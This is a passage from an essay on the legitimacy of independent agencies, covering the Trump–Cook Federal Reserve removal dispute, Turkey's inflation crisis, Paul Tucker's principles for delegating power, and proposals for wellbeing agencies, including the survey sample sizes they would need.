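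Congress could create a federal agency that adjusted policy to raise wellbeing, but under these rulings the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will if the agency moved money or enforced rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might ask whether other protected agencies had counterparts in the founding era, and a wellbeing agency has no obvious one. City governments depend on state law, so the FTC ruling would not settle the matter for them. According to the report, Congress could also list the permitted causes for removing a Federal Reserve governor or drop the protection altogether.

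### A committee of inquiry

In August 2026 the White House told Cook that Trump was again considering dismissing her. On 9 October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry". President William Taft had used a committee of the same name a century earlier to decide whether he had cause to dismiss two customs officials. Roberts had mentioned Taft's committee in his opinion as going beyond what the law required.

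Trump named three people to the committee: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who heads the agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, acting director of the Office of Government Ethics and Trump's choice for Labor Secretary. They must report findings of fact and recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*. The hearing is closed to the public, but Trump's order promised a transcript. The White House moved the hearing from early November to 14 December 2026. Meanwhile, both sides asked the judge to put Cook's lawsuit on hold, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported.

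Cook's lawyers at first considered sending her to the White House hearing, but in November they refused unless the rules changed. According to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*, they objected that Hassett's comments on the case showed he had already made up his mind, that Cook had to hand over documents at once but would see the government's only seven days before the hearing, and that nobody would tell them what "cause" meant. The White House had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

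The committee gives Cook most of what the Court said Trump had left out, but its members owe their jobs to him and he can dismiss them. The FTC ruling treats that dependence as the proper way to keep officials accountable, but the same dependence makes them poor judges of a dispute between the president and someone else. Their report will not be final, because Cook can go back to court, where judges would apply the "substantial threshold". In November the investment bank TD Cowen put Trump's chance of removing her at about 25%, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German finance site.

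The Federal Reserve's inspector general is reviewing whether another governor, Michelle Bowman, whom Trump appointed, broke the Fed's rules by attending a private Bank of America dinner the day after the June rate decision. Officials may not discuss monetary policy from the second Saturday before a meeting until the end of the day after it. Bowman says she disclosed nothing new, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عشاء مصرفي يضع نائبة رئيس «الفيدرالي» تحت التحقيق*. This case differs in that the allegation concerns her conduct in office and the investigator does not work for the president. He does work inside the central bank, however, so outsiders may suspect him of leniency.

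The Senate may matter more than the hearing, because Democrats will control it from 3 January 2027, less than three weeks after the hearing. Trump could dismiss Cook after that, but the Senate would have to confirm her replacement. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported that Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat who led the senators asking for the Bowman review, is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee after her party's gains in the midterms.

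On 28 October, Cook was one of two members who wanted a rise when the committee held rates between 3.75 and 4% by ten votes to two. She called for further increases on 20 November. Neither position suggests that she was intimidated. Her votes may simply reflect her view of inflation. But pressure can distort decisions even when it fails to intimidate, because a governor under threat has a reason to vote against the president to show that he has not frightened her. Outsiders cannot tell which motive explains her votes.

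### When the pressure works

Richard Nixon pushed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election, and the White House tapes recorded him doing it. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, used that episode to estimate the harm from such pressure in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). He used presidents' daily diaries from 1933 to 2016 to count their meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had about 160, and Bill Clinton had six.

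Presidents also call central bankers during a crisis, so the number of conversations alone doesn't measure pressure. Other records show that Nixon was pressuring Burns in late 1971, so Drechsel required his statistical model to attribute that period's jump in conversations mostly to pressure. The model could then estimate how prices and output usually behaved after similar jumps. He found that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raised prices by roughly 7 to 8% over the following decade, or about 0.7% a year, with no lasting gain in output.

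The estimate depends heavily on one episode, and Nixon also froze wages and prices in 1971 and stopped exchanging dollars for gold, so some of the effect attributed to his calls may have come from those policies. The data also end before presidents applied pressure in public posts. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2019), by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, examined financial markets in the minutes after Trump's tweets criticizing the Federal Reserve. Investors lowered their forecasts of future interest rates slightly, which suggests they expected the pressure to have some effect.

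Turkey shows what can happen when a president succeeds in removing a central bank governor. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed the central bank's governor in July 2019 and his successor in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main rate to 19% on 18 March 2021. Erdoğan dismissed him two days later, by a decree published overnight.

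Starting that September, the new governor cut the rate from 19% to 14% in four months, while inflation rose from about 20% to 36%. People who expected more inflation swapped their savings for dollars, the lira lost almost half its value during 2021, and imports became more expensive. Inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices everywhere, but inflation in the euro area, which faced the same shock, peaked at 10.6%.

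Turkish output kept growing, by about 5% in 2022, and Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023. He then appointed officials who raised the policy rate from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. Inflation was still about 31% at the end of 2025. The benefits of low interest rates came before the vote and much of the harm came after it, which is the pattern central bank independence is supposed to prevent.

The United States is a long way from this. Trump chose Warsh as chairman, but Warsh led the committee that raised rates in September 2026. Rugaber reported that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the other members. This shows a practical advantage of committees, since replacing the chairman changes only one vote in twelve. When Erdoğan replaced the governor of Turkey's central bank, policy changed within months.

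### Fewer votes and shorter explanations

Lawful decisions inside a central bank can also change how it answers to the public. US law requires the rate-setting committee to meet at least four times a year, and the committee has scheduled eight meetings a year since 1981 by custom. Ben Bernanke began holding four press conferences a year in 2011, and Powell held one after every meeting from 2019. Warsh has shortened the press conferences and plans fewer votes on interest rates from 2027, and former officials have objected.

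Before his appointment, Warsh argued that central bankers talk too much, and that officials who publish forecasts and give frequent speeches become reluctant to contradict themselves. This argument has some merit. Rate changes work so slowly that voting every two months instead of every six weeks would hardly affect the economy. Members would also have more new data at each meeting, and they could still meet in an emergency, as they did twice in March 2020.

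But there is also a record of how each member voted, and each press conference lets reporters ask follow-up questions. The Bank of England was already publishing its minutes faster, following a review by Warsh, when it cut its scheduled decisions from twelve a year to eight in 2016. Americans would get both fewer votes and less explanation. The study of Federal Reserve transcripts found that publicity made newcomers prepare harder but debate less freely. This gives Warsh little support, because the study concerned records of the private discussion. A press conference takes place after the vote, so shortening it does little to free the debate.

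The council with a weekly budget system faces the same choice, because the software does not have to make changes every week. If the system acted once a quarter, it could pool its 2,000 weekly answers into 26,000 for each decision. Chance would then move the average by about 0.012 points instead of 0.045, so the system could detect smaller effects. Residents would have four decisions a year to examine instead of 52.

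### Attacks on the figures

Slower decisions help only if people trust the data behind them. On 1 August 2025, three weeks before Pulte's letter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. Revisions are routine because many employers respond late, but this one was unusually large.

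Trump has also attacked the official figures for GDP, the total output of the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis produces these figures and the price index that the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% inflation target. Neither agency's head has a governor's protection from dismissal, so a president who could not remove governors could still appoint the people who measure whether the board has met its goals.

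Turkey went further. In January 2022, weeks after the official statistics office reported 36% inflation, Erdoğan replaced its head. When the office reported 85.5% that October, ENAG, a group of independent Turkish economists, put the figure at 185%. ENAG's methods have critics too, but with a gap that wide, Turks could no longer use the official rate to judge how badly the central bank had missed its target.

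Officials could distort life satisfaction more easily than prices, without falsifying any answers. The economist Angus Deaton found in 2012 that Americans rated their lives about 0.6 points lower when interviewers asked about politics first. That is more than ten times the weekly noise in the city's survey. An official could produce a record year by moving one question, so the people who run the budget system should not also control the questionnaire.

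## Paul Tucker's tests for legitimate unelected power

All four central banks have faced some version of the complaint that officials whom voters cannot remove hold too much power. Paul Tucker, the former central banker with whom Monnet disagrees, offered a general way to judge such complaints in *Unelected Power* (2018). His Principles for Delegation are tests for whether a government should create an independent agency and how to design it. Tucker calls an agency independent if its officials control their own policy tools, have secure jobs, and do not need politicians to approve their budget every year.

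Tucker worries most about what happens when policy fails. Voters who blame a government for a recession can replace it without losing faith in elections, but they cannot replace a monetary policy committee, so its mistakes may turn them against the whole system of government. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), he warns against relying on good results alone to make an institution acceptable, because every institution eventually has bad results.

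He also rejects the common argument that independence is justified because officials know more than ministers. Experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to an elected politician. Britain set interest rates this way in the mid-1990s, when Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, advised the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, at monthly meetings and the Treasury published the minutes. In May 1995 George recommended a rate rise and Clarke refused. Clarke already had expert advice, so any argument that he should not have had the decision needs a different reason.

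### When to delegate

Tucker would allow an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if it passes seven tests, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from the book:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. The goal concerns a serious harm to society, and people's preferences about it are reasonably stable.
3. Governments have trouble committing themselves to a settled policy.
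4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can assess them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, and will not shift the balance of political power.
6. The legislature's committees can check both how well the agency does its job and whether the arrangement itself still makes sense.
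7. Society can give officials enough esteem for meeting the goal to keep them loyal to it.

Central banks pass the commitment test because of time inconsistency. On its own, that test would justify delegating far too much, since almost every part of government is tempted to break its promises. In 1997 Alan Blinder suggested that an independent body could do much of the work of designing taxes. Tucker replies in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that the public does not want unelected officials to make big choices about distribution or basic values. His fifth test therefore leaves taxes to elected politicians, even if they break their promises about them.

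The test about esteem fills a gap in the economic theory. Kydland and Prescott showed why a government should bind itself to a rule, but Tucker objects that they assumed somebody would keep it. Appointed officials have temptations too, such as a well-paid job at a bank after leaving office. He thinks they will resist if their standing with colleagues and the public depends on meeting a target that anyone can check. The threat of losing that standing then serves the same purpose as the penalty in Walsh's contract, but it does not always work. Arthur Burns was a distinguished economist when he gave in to Nixon, and he damaged his reputation by doing so.

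Tucker also gives an argument for central bank independence that does not depend on time inconsistency. Suppose a government owes £1,000 billion at fixed interest rates and prices unexpectedly rise by 10%. The debt loses about £91 billion of its real value, so the lenders have in effect paid a tax that no parliament approved. Tucker concludes that ministers are the last people who should control the creation of money, because they could use it to escape the legislature's control over taxation. On this view, an independent central bank protects the separation of powers. It is not a fourth branch of government, because the legislature can rewrite or repeal its mandate, though Tucker treats the ECB as an exception.

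### How to design the agency

Five further rules, which Tucker calls design precepts, govern the agency's structure. Under the first, legislators must write down its purposes and powers, with an objective that outsiders can monitor. They must rank multiple objectives, so that officials pursue the second only as far as the first allows. The British law ranks them with the words "subject to that", but the American law doesn't rank them. Legislators must also understand the objective. Tucker doubts that many could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate", roughly the rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, but he expects that they could explain why low inflation is good. Any power to override the agency must appear in the law, and politicians must use it openly.

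The procedural rules require a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms. Two separate authorities must agree on appointments, so that no single politician can fill the committee with allies. The agency must publish operating principles explaining how it intends to use its discretion. Tucker contrasts this with central banks before 2008, which said little about the terms on which they would rescue a bank.

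In Tucker's scheme, transparency has to support two kinds of accountability. The agency answers to the legislature for how it does its job, and legislators answer to voters for creating and keeping the agency. Both kinds require usable information, including data that lets outsiders check the agency's forecasts afterwards.

The last precept is that legislators should decide in advance what happens when a disaster pushes an agency to the edge of its powers. Officials who want to do something legal that nobody imagined when the law was passed should first consult elected politicians. Only the legislature, or ministers using powers it has given them, may extend the agency's authority. Tucker thinks the ECB should have consulted politicians in this way during its crisis. Britain came closer to following the precept in March 2020, when the Chancellor approved the higher limit on bond purchases.

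Tucker also wants officials to stay out of debates beyond their mandate. Alan Greenspan entered such debates as chairman of the Federal Reserve when he publicly supported tax cuts and the privatization of Social Security, the state pension, as Chris Hughes recalls in *Banking on Democracy*.

### Why judges cannot supply the missing consent

Tucker thinks courts must be able to make an unelected agency obey the law, follow fair procedures and give reasons. But he thinks this cannot cure a democratic deficit, which arises when elected representatives never made the important choices.

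If a law tells an agency only to act in "the public interest", judges have no clear standard to enforce. They can accept the agency's choice or substitute their own, and either way someone unelected sets the policy. Tucker points out that courts are badly placed to make policy because they decide one dispute at a time, cannot consult the public on their principles, and do not have to defend their decisions to legislators.

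His example is American competition law. For decades judges treated markets dominated by a few large firms as dangerous in themselves. From the 1970s they adopted the view of University of Chicago economists, who cared mainly about efficiency and consumer prices. The change affected which mergers were allowed across the whole economy, yet Congress had not rewritten the main statutes. The German ruling on the ECB's bond purchases had a similar limitation. Judges could demand that the bank weigh savers' losses, but they could not tell it how much voters wanted those losses to count.

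Tucker would still have the courts review an agency, lightly if its design passes his tests, more strictly if it does not, and most strictly when basic rights are at stake.

### Scoring interest rates and bank supervision

The table applies Tucker's wording to two jobs that many central banks do. The scores are judgements, and he might dispute some of them.

| Test | Committee with a 2% inflation target | Bank supervisor |
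|---|---|---|
| Goal that can be specified | Yes | Only partly |
| Settled public preferences | Mostly | Mostly |
| Commitment problem | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable tools and outside experts | Yes for interest rates, less so for bond purchases | Partly |
| No big distributive choices | Disputed | Disputed |
| Effective legislative oversight | Yes, though it depends on good questions | Weak |
| Esteem for meeting the goal | Usually | Weak, since nobody sees the failures it prevents |
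| Monitorable, ranked objectives | Yes in Britain, not in the United States | Usually not |
| Equal votes and shared appointments | Appointments fall short in Britain | Varies |
| Published operating principles | Partly | Partly |
| Transparency | Strong | Weak until a bank fails |
| Rules for emergencies | Partly | Partly |

Even the strongest case has weaknesses. In Britain, the Chancellor alone chooses the four external members of the Monetary Policy Committee, and Parliament's Treasury Committee can question but not veto them. The United States does better on appointments, which need the Senate's approval, but it fails the first design precept because the Federal Reserve's goals are unranked, as they were under New Zealand's dual mandate.

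Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, has also challenged the commitment test. He told Tucker in 2017 that the case for independence had lost its force because the main problem was now too little inflation. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates hurt savers, who vote in large numbers, and lenders would have suspected ministers of trying to inflate away the public debt. The inflation that began in 2021 weakened Summers's argument more directly, since too little inflation was no longer the main problem.

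Bank supervision does worse on Tucker's tests because much of it is secret. Supervisors check whether banks take reckless risks and whether they have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They cannot publish a warning about a weak bank without risking a run on it, so legislators learn how well supervisors have done only after a bank collapses. Even then, the usual objective, "safety and soundness", gives legislators little to measure. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Because the warnings were confidential, Congress could not have asked about them in time.

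Tucker still wants supervisors to be independent, because politicians like lending booms and are reluctant to end them. He would make the supervisors' objective easier to monitor by having elected politicians choose how severe a shock the banking system must withstand while it keeps making payments and loans. Legislators could then compare published stress tests with that standard without seeing each bank's files. He also wants a separate committee for each of a central bank's jobs, with most members serving on only one, so that more visible jobs do not crowd out the rest.

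Credit policy does worst on Tucker's tests. Under such a policy, a central bank would lend on better terms to chosen borrowers, such as builders of wind farms or firms in poor regions. It fails the test on settled preferences because people disagree about who deserves cheap credit, and the test on distribution because its whole purpose is to favour some borrowers over others. In *On Central Bank Independence*, Tucker complains that by 2018–19 central bankers themselves were embracing calls to steer credit to address problems such as climate change and inequality. He would leave such choices to elected politicians. If a central bank must buy private companies' debt, he wants it to cover as many sectors as possible and to choose individual bonds by a formula.

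A formula does not remove the distributive effects, however. In a review of the book, Van 't Klooster notes that the ECB's purchases of company bonds strongly favoured carbon-intensive industries. Those industries issue many bonds, so a bank that buys in proportion to the market lends heavily to them. Tucker's rule prevents officials from choosing which firms to favour, but they still end up supporting the firms that the market already finances.

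### Failing some of the tests

No central bank passes every test. Van 't Klooster writes that Tucker's Principles contain between 17 and more than 40 conditions, depending on how one counts the sub-clauses. He finds it implausible that an agency loses its legitimacy by failing any one of them, such as the ban on "ruinous fines". He suggests reading them as sufficient conditions, so an agency that meets them all is acceptable, but one that doesn't may still be acceptable.

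A more sympathetic review in The American Interest treats Tucker's tests as best practice, because governments will keep delegating regardless of what philosophers think. Its example of a bad delegation, taken from the book, is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which William Pulte now runs. Congress gave the agency the conflicting goals of widening home ownership, limiting risk and protecting financial stability, and put one person in charge. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the director's protection from dismissal.

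Tucker argues that an independent agency that fails the tests but could pass them has a legitimacy problem that better laws can fix. An agency that could never pass should, in his view, go back under political control. He also sees a loss when politicians keep a job that an independent agency could legitimately do better.

### Whether any rate decision leaves distribution alone

On this reading, the test about distributive choices is the most dangerous one for central banks, because they may be unable to meet it however they are redesigned. Suppose inflation is 5%, the target is 2%, and removing each point of inflation takes one extra percentage point of unemployment for a year. In a labour force of 30 million, a committee that must reach the target "in the medium term" could put 900,000 more people out of work for one year, or 300,000 for three years. Both options add the same total unemployment,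 but the second spares 600,000 people and may leave the others jobless for long enough to lose their skills.

Tucker's test restricts the choices unelected officials make, rather than the effects of their decisions. Their interest rate decisions may change who gains and who loses, provided the mandate tells them what to do when they face a large trade-off. He holds elected governments, which can raise unemployment benefit or tax the winners, responsible for the resulting distribution. A mandate could also set the speed of adjustment by naming a deadline. Van 't Klooster answers that legislators would have to update such detailed instructions often, which would undo the insulation they wanted.

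Peter Dietsch (2019) argues in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* that if nobody unelected may make distributive choices, governments would have to repeal central bank independence. He considers repeal as undesirable as leaving the consequences of monetary policy unchecked, and looks for institutions that would manage the tension.

The result therefore depends on how "big" is interpreted. Every central bank fails the test if it is read strictly. A looser reading permits ordinary rate-setting, but someone must still decide which choices are too big, and Tucker accepts that only politics can settle what counts as political.

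### Guardians, bosses and the right to object

The political scientist Robert Dahl made a more general objection to rule by experts in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), which examined "guardianship", the old idea that the people best qualified by knowledge and virtue should govern. He denied that anyone has expert knowledge of what society should want. He added that even technical decisions involve judgements about how much risk to accept. An economist, for example, can estimate the chance of a recession without knowing how large a chance voters would tolerate.

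Dahl accepted that people may delegate decisions if they keep final control and can take the power back. By this standard, New Zealand's central bank is not a guardian, but the ECB comes much closer to being one because its mandate is so hard to change.

David Estlund, who named the "expert/boss fallacy", asks for more than Tucker. His *Democratic Authority* (2008) requires the justification for political power to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He argues that even if some people are wiser, others can reasonably disagree about who they are and may suspect that the usual credentials carry hidden biases. A central bank board drawn almost entirely from male bankers and civil servants is open to that suspicion.

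Tucker's nearest equivalent is what he calls a robustness test. He asks whether conservatism, liberalism, republicanism and a moderate social democracy each give their followers reasons to accept an agency that meets his Principles, and concludes that they do. This shows that citizens could accept such an agency but not that they have, which is why he insists on public debate before legislators delegate.

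The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not living at the mercy of someone else's will. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that public power is compatible with freedom if citizens can contest what it does. They need published reasons to challenge, a channel for their complaints, and a forum that will hear them properly. Rate-setters publish their reasons, but a builder who loses his job after a rate rise can write to an MP who has no power over the decision, and the Germans who got a hearing in court could not read all the documents used to answer their case.

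Letting people appeal against each rate decision would destroy the certainty that rate-setting is meant to provide. Pettit doesn't demand such appeals, and in a 2004 article he argued that some decisions, such as where to draw electoral boundaries, are safer away from elected politicians. Citizens can more usefully contest the mandate, the appointments and the operating principles, so regular reviews, like the inquiry British MPs opened in 2026, matter more than any single hearing.

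### How often legislators should return to the question

Leah Downey (2021) argues in *Democratizing Money* that legislators should constantly revisit the powers they delegate. A legislature that sets limits once and then leaves experts alone gradually loses control, she argues, because the experts come to shape what legislators can imagine doing. Under her alternative, "iterative governance", legislatures must know their power over an agency and regularly show it. She proposes that Congress renew the Federal Reserve's charter at regular intervals and issue annual guidance on credit, much as it passes annual budgets.

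Hughes, who chairs the Economic Security Project, an American campaign group, replies that Congress already does much of this. Since 1980 it has changed which banks the Federal Reserve regulates, required the Fed to run stress tests, and allowed it to lend to medium-sized firms. He thinks constant intervention would take time and reduce competence. But his examples only partly answer Downey, because Congress mostly rearranged the Fed's duties and in none of these cases told it how to weigh jobs against prices.

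Dominic Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, objects that voters hate inflation more than almost anything else, so giving politicians more control would not serve the people Downey wants to empower. He also argues that healthy democracies put some matters, such as free speech, beyond the legislature's reach, though he concedes that monetary policy does not rank that high.

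Part of the disagreement disappears if independence is a matter of degree. Tucker distinguishes agencies insulated from the executive, from the legislature, or from both. America's Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has to ask Congress for money every year, so it is less independent than the Federal Reserve. Some philosophers would go further and give a central bank only as much independence as it needs to resist pressure before elections. A legislature could leave interest rates alone and still forbid certain bond purchases. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested in 1994 that a two-thirds majority of the legislature should be able to dismiss the bank's head.

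Judged this way, Downey's two proposals are very different. Regular renewal has a precedent, since Congress chartered the Federal Reserve's regional banks for only 20 years in 1913 and made the charters permanent in 1927. A review every decade or two would hardly affect expectations of the next rate decision, although the need for renewal can end a central bank, as it did after Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832. Annual guidance on credit would go much further, because it would let politicians direct cheap loans to favoured voters in an election year.

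## Proposals for independent wellbeing agencies

Tucker would delegate power to unelected officials only if they pursue a goal that outsiders can monitor. Some economists think life satisfaction could be such a goal for much of government. Since 2014 the British, Welsh and New Zealand governments have supported some kind of wellbeing institution, and researchers have proposed stronger ones. None of the existing institutions has controlled a policy the way a monetary policy committee controls interest rates.

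### The case for a single goal

Governments have to weigh the benefits of hospitals, buses and police against one another, usually without stating how much of one they would give up for another. Richard Layard, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), has long argued that ministers should compare these services by how much each improves people's lives. He makes the basic case with Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and Christian Krekel in *A happy choice* (2019). They want to measure the improvement by people's own evaluations of their lives, because this respects citizens as political agents.

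In 2015 Layard and Gus O'Donnell, a former head of Britain's civil service, suggested how to turn the idea into a budget. Officials would estimate how much each policy raises life satisfaction, divide by its cost, and fund the policies with the highest ratios until the money ran out. Advocates call a one-point rise for one person for one year a WELLBY. Suppose £300,000 of debt advice raises life satisfaction by 0.6 points for a year for 500 people, or 300 WELLBYs. If the same money spent on late-night buses raises it by 0.04 points for a year for 3,000 passengers, or 120 WELLBYs, a council would fund the debt advice first.

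This method counts harms that monetary measures leave out. The economist Christopher Barrington-Leigh notes in *Life satisfaction and sustainability* (2021) that unemployment hurts people much more than the loss of income alone would. A finance ministry that counted only lost wages would therefore undervalue a scheme that keeps people in work. Layard and O'Donnell take the total budget as given. Barrington-Leigh thinks this is too cautious, because researchers can also estimate how much raising taxes lowers life satisfaction.

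### Two designs from 2021

In March 2021, Dolan, Layard and colleagues complained in *Shaping the post-Covid World* that governments were judging policies almost entirely by infections, hospital admissions and deaths. They proposed two new bodies for Britain. A wellbeing impacts agency would keep one set of figures, for use across government, showing how much each kind of policy raises wellbeing. A separate commission, including groups such as those involved in palliative care, would ensure that the agency's methods had wide support. In Collateral Global's *Making Policy Better*, Dolan described the commission's job as "to advise".

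Neither body would decide anything. The agency would be more like the statisticians who compile the price index than the committee that votes on interest rates. But a body that controls a figure can become powerful if the law attaches consequences to that figure. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares the cost of new medicines with the years of healthy life they add, and the health service must normally pay for the ones NICE recommends. In *Wellbeing matters to everyone*, Michael Sanders (2024) calls this power "quasi-regulatory". If Parliament made departments fund whatever scored best on the agency's figures, the agency would in effect set their budgets.

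In Barrington-Leigh's design, statisticians would first ask people about their life satisfaction and their circumstances, and estimate how much each circumstance matters. They could then combine cheaper measures, such as unemployment and air pollution, into an index that they could update more often than the survey. The estimates would also go into a public "Database of Happiness Coefficients", which departments would use to forecast the effects of their plans. Scientists and civil society groups would run the database, at least at first, much as the UN's climate panel collects evidence on climate change.

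The third part does include power to decide, with independent agencies setting physical limits on things like fish catches, groundwater use and pollution. Barrington-Leigh wants these limits because nobody can calculate how, say, gradual soil erosion will affect people's lives decades from now. He thinks economists wasted two decades on theories of the ideal amount of climate action when governments could have started by stopping the growth in emissions.

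Barrington-Leigh gives independent agencies binding power over the choices that life satisfaction cannot guide, and leaves the rest to elected politicians. His reason is uncertainty, but fishing quotas also pass Tucker's commitment test, because every government is tempted to allow one more year of heavy fishing. They do worse on distribution. To the objection that limits could be costly, Barrington-Leigh replies that material changes matter less than people expect. In projections he made with a colleague, changes in income and healthy life expectancy by 2050 would probably move the world's average life satisfaction by less than one point, while changes in a few non-material conditions could move it by nearly 3.5. But a small change in the world average could still include a large loss for a port whose fishing fleet closed.

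### What governments built

The table sets out the power each body had, or would have had.

| Institution | Period | Strongest power | Who could ignore or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Works Centre for Wellbeing, Britain | 2014–2024 | Publish evidence | Its funders |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | Since 2016 | Review a public body and recommend changes | The public body, if it publishes its reasons |
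| Wellbeing duties in New Zealand's budget law | 2020–2026 | Make ministers and the Treasury report | Parliament |
| Wellbeing impacts agency and commission | Proposed 2021 | Supply figures and advise | Ministers |
| Barrington-Leigh's limit-setting agencies | Proposed 2021 | Set binding physical limits | Left open |

The What Works Centre had the least formal power but some lasting influence. It helped get wellbeing into the British Treasury's official guidance on judging spending proposals. Then its original grants ran out and it could not replace them. What Works Wellbeing's *Statement of closure* (2023) attributes this to the lack of any department responsible for wellbeing, saying that "when it's everyone's job, it's no one's responsibility." Sanders gives the same explanation. The Centre's history shows why Tucker makes secure funding part of independence, since its funders could stop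 paying without having to reject its findings.

The Welsh Commissioner has a firmer legal basis. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner, who reviews whether public bodies are protecting people not yet born. A public body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow a review's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response. This is weaker than the duty described on the Commissioner's website, which says public bodies must follow the recommendations. The recommendations take effect only if the public body agrees, whereas the Australian central bank's decision stands unless ministers overrule it.

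*Fit for the Future* (March 2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Act's first ten years. According to the report, Commissioners had used the review power only twice, and witnesses repeatedly criticized the Act's "lack of teeth". Campaigners had tried and failed to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. An accounting rule stopped the Commissioner from carrying over money to pay for reviews. The committee wanted the next government to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges, and letting the Senedd, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the Commissioner.

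Some of the public bodies involved, including health and environment organizations, preferred the present arrangement because they feared that enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports in *A year of impact powering change* that it gave advice on 492 occasions and that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half the recommendations in its 2025 report. These are the office's own figures, though, and accepting a recommendation takes little effort. The Commissioner, Derek Walker, could not order a pause in approvals of AI data centres, but in November 2026 he called for one until Wales had national guidance, as Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.

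For New Zealand's first Wellbeing Budget, in 2019, the Labour government made departments assess how their spending proposals would affect 12 areas of life. Barrington-Leigh notes that officials had not derived these areas from evidence on life satisfaction. A 2020 law then required the finance minister to state wellbeing objectives each year, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill Strengthening Fiscal Responsibility* (2025). The Treasury also had to publish wellbeing reports, but neither requirement specified what ministers should fund.

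The next government repealed both duties. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) proposed the repeal, which took effect on 1 July 2026 under the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*. Inside Government (2026) reported that Nicola Willis, the finance minister, wanted the Treasury to concentrate on economic advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas". The campaign group WEAll Aotearoa had called the change "a significant step backward" in its *Public Finance Act Submission*.

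The same coalition also narrowed the Reserve Bank's mandate (Waatea News, *Beyond the Bottom Line*) but left the Bank in charge of interest rates. Officials had feared that markets would react badly if the Bank were overridden. Nobody expected them to react badly to the loss of a wellbeing report, because no lender or employer had made plans that depended on it.

### How many people a survey needs

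A wellbeing agency with real power would need a target as useful as 2% inflation. Statistical offices could measure life satisfaction every month, as they do inflation. But price collectors mostly compare the same product from one month to the next, so the difference between an expensive item and a cheap one cancels out. Most wellbeing surveys question different people each time, and individual ratings vary widely, with a standard deviation of about two points. To tell a real change in the average from chance, each survey needs this many respondents:

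n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With s = 2 and d = 0.05, n is 8 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 25,000. Halving d quadruples n.

| Change in average life satisfaction | Respondents needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 251 |
| 0.2 | 1,568 |
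| 0.1 | 6,272 |
| 0.05 | 25,088 |
| 0.01 | 627,200 |

A city would have to work hard to raise average life satisfaction by even 0.05. If debt advice raised a client's life satisfaction by half a point, one resident in ten would have to receive it. With 2,000 answers a week, the city's budget system could reliably detect only week-to-week changes of about 0.18 or more. A quarter's 26,000 answers would be just enough to detect a change of 0.05 from the previous quarter. Statistics Canada, which Barrington-Leigh says asks more than 90,000 people a year, could do about the same for the whole country, but not for each province.

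Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A system that compared each week with the last at the 5% level would find two or three "significant" changes a year even if nothing had happened. If it moved money each time, it would cancel some services because of noise.

The city could ask the same people repeatedly, as a German panel survey has done since 1984. If people's answers in two rounds had a correlation of 0.6, about 10,000 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.05. But people drop out of panels, and those who leave may be unhappier than those who stay.

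The cheapest solution is to survey the people a policy affects. If the city chose at random who got debt advice first, it could compare 250 clients with 250 people still waiting and detect a half-point gain. It would learn more about debt advice from those 500 answers than from 50,000 answers across the whole city. It would also have to survey the passengers who lost a bus to pay for the advice, because the 500 answers wouldn't measure the effect on them.

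### Delays and changing scales

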